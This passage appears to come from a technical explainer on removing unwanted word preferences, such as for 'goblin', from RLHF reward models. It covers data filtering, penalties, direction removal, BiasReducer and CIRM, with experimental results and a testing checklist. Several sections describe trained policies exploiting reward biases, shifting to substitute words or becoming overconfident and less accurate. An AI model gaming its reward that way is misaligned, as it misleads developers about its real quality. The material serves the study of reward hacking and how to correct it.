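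The second argument seems stronger for any reward that a developer will reuse in later models, because each release is another chance for the habit to enter the training data. Even so, not every odd word justifies retraining the reward model. Counting the suspect words in rollouts at each checkpoint takes little effort, and it would distinguish a tic that stays at one response in 10,000 from one that doubles every few hundred steps.

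## Removing a word preference from the reward

A developer can correct a word preference in the preference data, in the reward model's weights, in the reward model's scores as they are used, or in the policy after training. Correcting the policy is usually easiest, but it leaves the cause in place. If OpenAI had only told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins and kept the reward, later models would probably have learned the habit again. Blocking the word's tokens during generation also leaves the cause in place, and it stops the model from using the word even when a user asks about folklore.

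### Filtering the preference data

The simplest filter deletes every preference pair in which only one response contains the word. In each remaining pair, a fixed bonus for the word would apply to both responses or to neither, so training does not directly teach the reward model that bonus.

In the keyword experiment, filtering out the biased pairs would delete 41 percent of the dataset, including many pairs that train the reward model to reject dangerous instructions. The filter would also have to be thorough, because Hahm and colleagues found that 5 percent of biased pairs had about as much effect as a fully biased dataset. If the filter missed one biased pair in 13, about 5 percent of the remaining pairs would still be biased. A search for "AI" also misses "artificial intelligence", which may be just as common in the better answers. And no filter can remove a preference that the reward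 model inherited from its base model.

The developer can instead keep the pairs and remove the correlation between the word and being chosen. For each pair in which only the chosen response contains "goblin", the developer adds a copy in which only the rejected response contains it, using the same one-word substitutions as in an audit. The word then appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, and the reward model can still learn from the difference in quality. He et al. added unwanted features only to rejected responses in their retraining data. Doing the same with a harmless word could teach the reward model to penalize it.

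### Subtracting a penalty

A penalty needs no retraining. If $n(y)$ is the number of times the word appears in a response, the corrected reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, n(y),$$

and the obvious choice for $\lambda$ is the uplift from edited pairs. But a single number can't correct a preference that depends on context. In the earlier example of a playful and a plain response, a penalty equal to the average uplift of 0.05 would leave +0.30 in the playful one and −0.30 in the plain one.

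A penalty also discourages legitimate uses of the word. When a user asks for a story about goblins, a response that keeps writing "the creatures" loses fewer points than one that writes "goblins". The developer could exempt prompts that contain "goblin", but the penalty would still apply when a user asks who captures the dwarves in *The Hobbit* and the response correctly says "goblins".

Finally, a near-synonym can take the word's place. Suppose a policy uses "goblin" in 1 percent of responses and "gremlin" in 0.2 percent, never both in the same response, and each word adds 0.3 points to the reward. The table shows how often the optimal policy would use each word before and after a penalty of 0.3 points on "goblin" alone.

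| β | Word | No penalty | Penalty on "goblin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | "goblin" | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | "gremlin" | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | "goblin" | 69.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | "gremlin" | 13.8% | 44.7% |

With the larger β, the penalty works fairly well, and "gremlin" becomes only slightly more common. With the smaller β, most responses mention goblins before the penalty is applied. The penalty removes the reward for "goblin", which leaves "gremlin" as the only rewarded word, and its share more than triples.

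Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe the general problem that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by GRPO with a Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of response. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Runs without the penalty showed neither change.

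The penalty therefore caused the damage, though perhaps not entirely by redirecting the pressure. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on every token discourages it directly. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning. Replacing "goblin" with "gremlin" would not harm accuracy, but it is an even easier substitution.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found a similar side effect on punctuation. They subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of the reward model GRM, used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs, and trained Gemma-2-9b on them with DPO. Its answers were about 22 percent shorter than when it was trained using the uncorrected scores, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66. With another reward model, FsfairX, the average stayed at 0.24.

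### Removing a direction from the reward model

Instead of counting a feature in the text, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed the reward model's internal representation of it. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers collected $h$ for responses with a feature and for matching responses without it, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for the feature. To correct a score, they removed the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

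$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 1 in almost all their experiments. They tested five reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong one. The long correct answers averaged 477 words and the short ones 171. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the long and short correct answers to the wrong one equally often. To test the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer and measured how much less often the reward model then preferred the correct answer to a wrong one. The table shows results before and after each correction, in percentage points for the hedging column and percentages for the others. The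 last column shows accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 with several corrections combined.

| Reward model | Short correct answer preferred | Long correct answer preferred | Accuracy lost to hedging | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 26.4 → 25.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 69.8 → 68.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
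| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 89.4 → 88.9 |

Only DeBERTa favoured long answers. The four newer models penalized them, probably because their developers had overcorrected for a length preference when curating the training data. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in every model, though not significantly in Skywork Llama. Correcting for hedging worked even better, reducing an average loss of 22.6 points to nearly zero.

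The correction had mixed results for position, meaning where the correct option appears in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork Llama's standard deviation stayed at about 7.6.

The method did not work well on sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing with it on 24 to 63 percent of the questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this rate for Skywork Qwen 8B from 36.5 to 16.0 percent on one benchmark. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model otherwise got wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. Apparently the same direction represents both agreeing with a wrong suggestion and accepting a correct one.

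The reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction can't correct this, because the effect depends on the prompt and is mixed with content. If a preference for "goblin" were part of a preference for one language model's style, removing the word's direction would leave the preference for other words that model often uses.

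### How much accuracy the correction costs

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent after either the length or the position correction and did not change after the uncertainty correction. In their statistical test, the researchers counted any loss smaller than five points as acceptable. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but the measured losses were much smaller.

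Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a change in the reward's scale. In one Skywork model, the uncertainty correction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 point. Training with a KL penalty depends on $r/\beta$, so shrinking the reward to a quarter of its scale has about the same effect as making β four times as large. A word's raw uplift could also fall by three quarters without shrinking relative to other differences in reward.

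The researchers also tested the length correction in best-of-64 selection. On mathematics problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, the corrected reward models selected better answers in four cases out of five, by a measure that adjusts for length. The researchers built new directions from AlpacaEval responses for this test instead of reusing those from the mathematics problems. A direction for a word might also need examples from the prompts where the preference for that word causes problems.

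### Applying the method to a word

Fein and colleagues mostly tested attributes broader than a word. The hedging test is the closest to a single-word test because its pairs differ in one set phrase, and its success suggests that the method could work for phrases like "Hope this helps!" It is an open question whether the method works for a single word in a long response.

Suppose that the last step of the reward model is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$, and let $d$ be the average difference in $h$ between responses with "goblin" and their edited partners. The uplift is then $w \cdot d$. With $p = d/\lVert d \rVert$ and $\alpha = 1$, the uplift after the correction is

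$$w \cdot d - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot d) = w \cdot d - w \cdot d = 0.$$

After the correction, the average uplift on the pairs used to find the direction is always exactly zero, even if the correction doesn't help on other text. Repeating the audit on those pairs therefore can't show whether the correction works more generally.

By the same calculation, the correction can also reduce the uplift of related words. If "gremlin" has the same uplift as "goblin", and its average difference has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $d$, the correction removes 80 percent of the uplift for "gremlin". This is an advantage over a penalty, which affects only the words on its list. But if "goblin" and harmless jokes have similar representations, the correction will also remove some of the reward for being playful, which the developer may want to keep. Building the direction from pairs that replace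 "goblin" with "rascal" instead of "culprit" should reduce this loss, since "rascal" is playful too.

### BiasReducer

Removing a direction from $h$ has the same effect on the score as removing it from the weights $w$ of the final layer. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits those weights, with separate edits for each dataset. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

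It begins by training a small network to represent the difference between two responses, with one number reserved for each attribute. Measurements such as word counts, along with rewrites that deliberately increase or decrease most of the attributes, give each number its meaning. For attribute $a$, the method then finds the direction $C_a$ in which $h$ varies with that number and edits the final layer:

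$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

The method uses the strength $\lambda$ that changes the rewards most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes twice, once by how strongly the reward varies with each attribute and once by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and applies either the best edit or a combination of up to four. This step needs responses and rewards but no preference labels.

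The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the same models either with rewritten responses or with extra pairs in the style of RRM, one of the designs from the keyword experiment.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM-style training | Training on rewrites | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
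| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

Overcorrecting can raise a reward model's score on these benchmarks. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100 percent. The limit on accuracy loss gives some protection against this, but the training results are better evidence. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B by GRPO with one of the original reward models, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward, it grew only to 285 words, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers 4.53 out of 10 for quality, compared with 4.29 for the original reward. A Llama policy also gave shorter answers with the edited reward, at nearly the same quality.

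The editing step should also work for a word preference if the developer supplies edited pairs, but the automatic parts probably wouldn't. If one response in 1,000 mentions goblins, the researchers' 53,678 training pairs would contain only about 107 responses that mention them, too few to find a reliable direction. The ranking would also tend to put a rare word last, because both of its measures average over all responses. Because the method relies on natural responses, it could also mistake a sign of quality for a bias.

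### CIRM

Shinoda and colleagues intervene deeper in the network with a method called CIRM. It targets five features that a program can count: characters, paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they calculated how strongly each neuron's activity at the last token correlates with each count. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the activity of the most strongly correlated neurons with their median values. The later layers then receive the same values from those neurons whether the response has many exclamation marks or none.

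The intervention changes 1.7 percent of the neurons in GRM and 0.085 percent in FsfairX. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 88.96 to 89.13 percent for GRM and from 86.68 to 86.80 percent for FsfairX. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to choose DPO pairs for Llama-3-8B, CIRM raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5 to 41.9 percent, slightly above the rate achieved with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

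Of the features tested in these studies, the number of exclamation marks is the closest to a single word, and the results for it are weak. On pairs in which the better response has fewer exclamation marks, GRM's accuracy did not change, and FsfairX's rose from 71.13 to 72.16 percent, which is consistent with one more correct choice out of 97. Among GRM's pairs that differed in the number of exclamation marks, the share in which the preferred response had more fell from 67.6 to 61.9 percent with CIRM. Yet the trained Gemma policy used almost as many as before, 0.49 per answer instead of 0.50.

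For a word as rare as "goblin", 500 ordinary examples are too few, so a developer would have to use edited pairs to find the neurons. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when many parts of the network carry the bias.

### Testing the corrected reward

An audit of the corrected reward model can't establish by itself that the correction will work in training. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and audit data but different starting policies. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, improves quality but shifts another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and only lowers quality in the fourth. Every score calculated from the audit data is identical in all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each response. They also surveyed 30 published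 works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another.

They also prove that an evaluator can tell these cases apart by measuring quality and the other biases in responses from policies trained with and without the correction. The guarantee covers only the biases the evaluator measures. The test for a word preference could run as follows.

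1. **Repeat the paired audit on new edited pairs.** Include the word, its near-synonyms, rare control words and placebo swaps, and report each style of response separately. Divide each uplift by the corrected model's own spread of rewards within a prompt. The word should now score about the same as the controls.
2. **Check legitimate uses.** The reward model should still prefer the right answer when it contains the word, as in the question about *The Hobbit*.
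3. **Check general accuracy.** Choose the largest acceptable loss before looking at the result, and make it smaller than five points.
4. **Run a short training test.** Train one copy of the policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, adjusting β for any change in scale. Count the word, its synonyms and the controls in both, with and without the relevant system prompt, and compare the quality of the answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies.
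5. **Look for substitutes that nobody listed.** Kocher and colleagues' method of finding favoured tokens can compare the two trained policies directly.

The training test needs a prompt that makes the word reasonably common. At the 5 percent significance level and with 80 percent power, distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300 responses from each policy, while distinguishing 0.01 percent from 0.02 percent takes about 235,000. Best-of-N sampling can replace training and takes less compute, but it can miss a substitution that develops over many steps.

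If "goblin" becomes rarer but "gremlin" becomes more common, the reward favours a group of words and the developer has corrected only one of them. A direction averaged over several creature words, or balanced preference data covering all of them, would work better. If "rascal" and every other playful word become rarer too, the correction has also removed some of the playfulness that a reward like the Nerdy one was meant to encourage.
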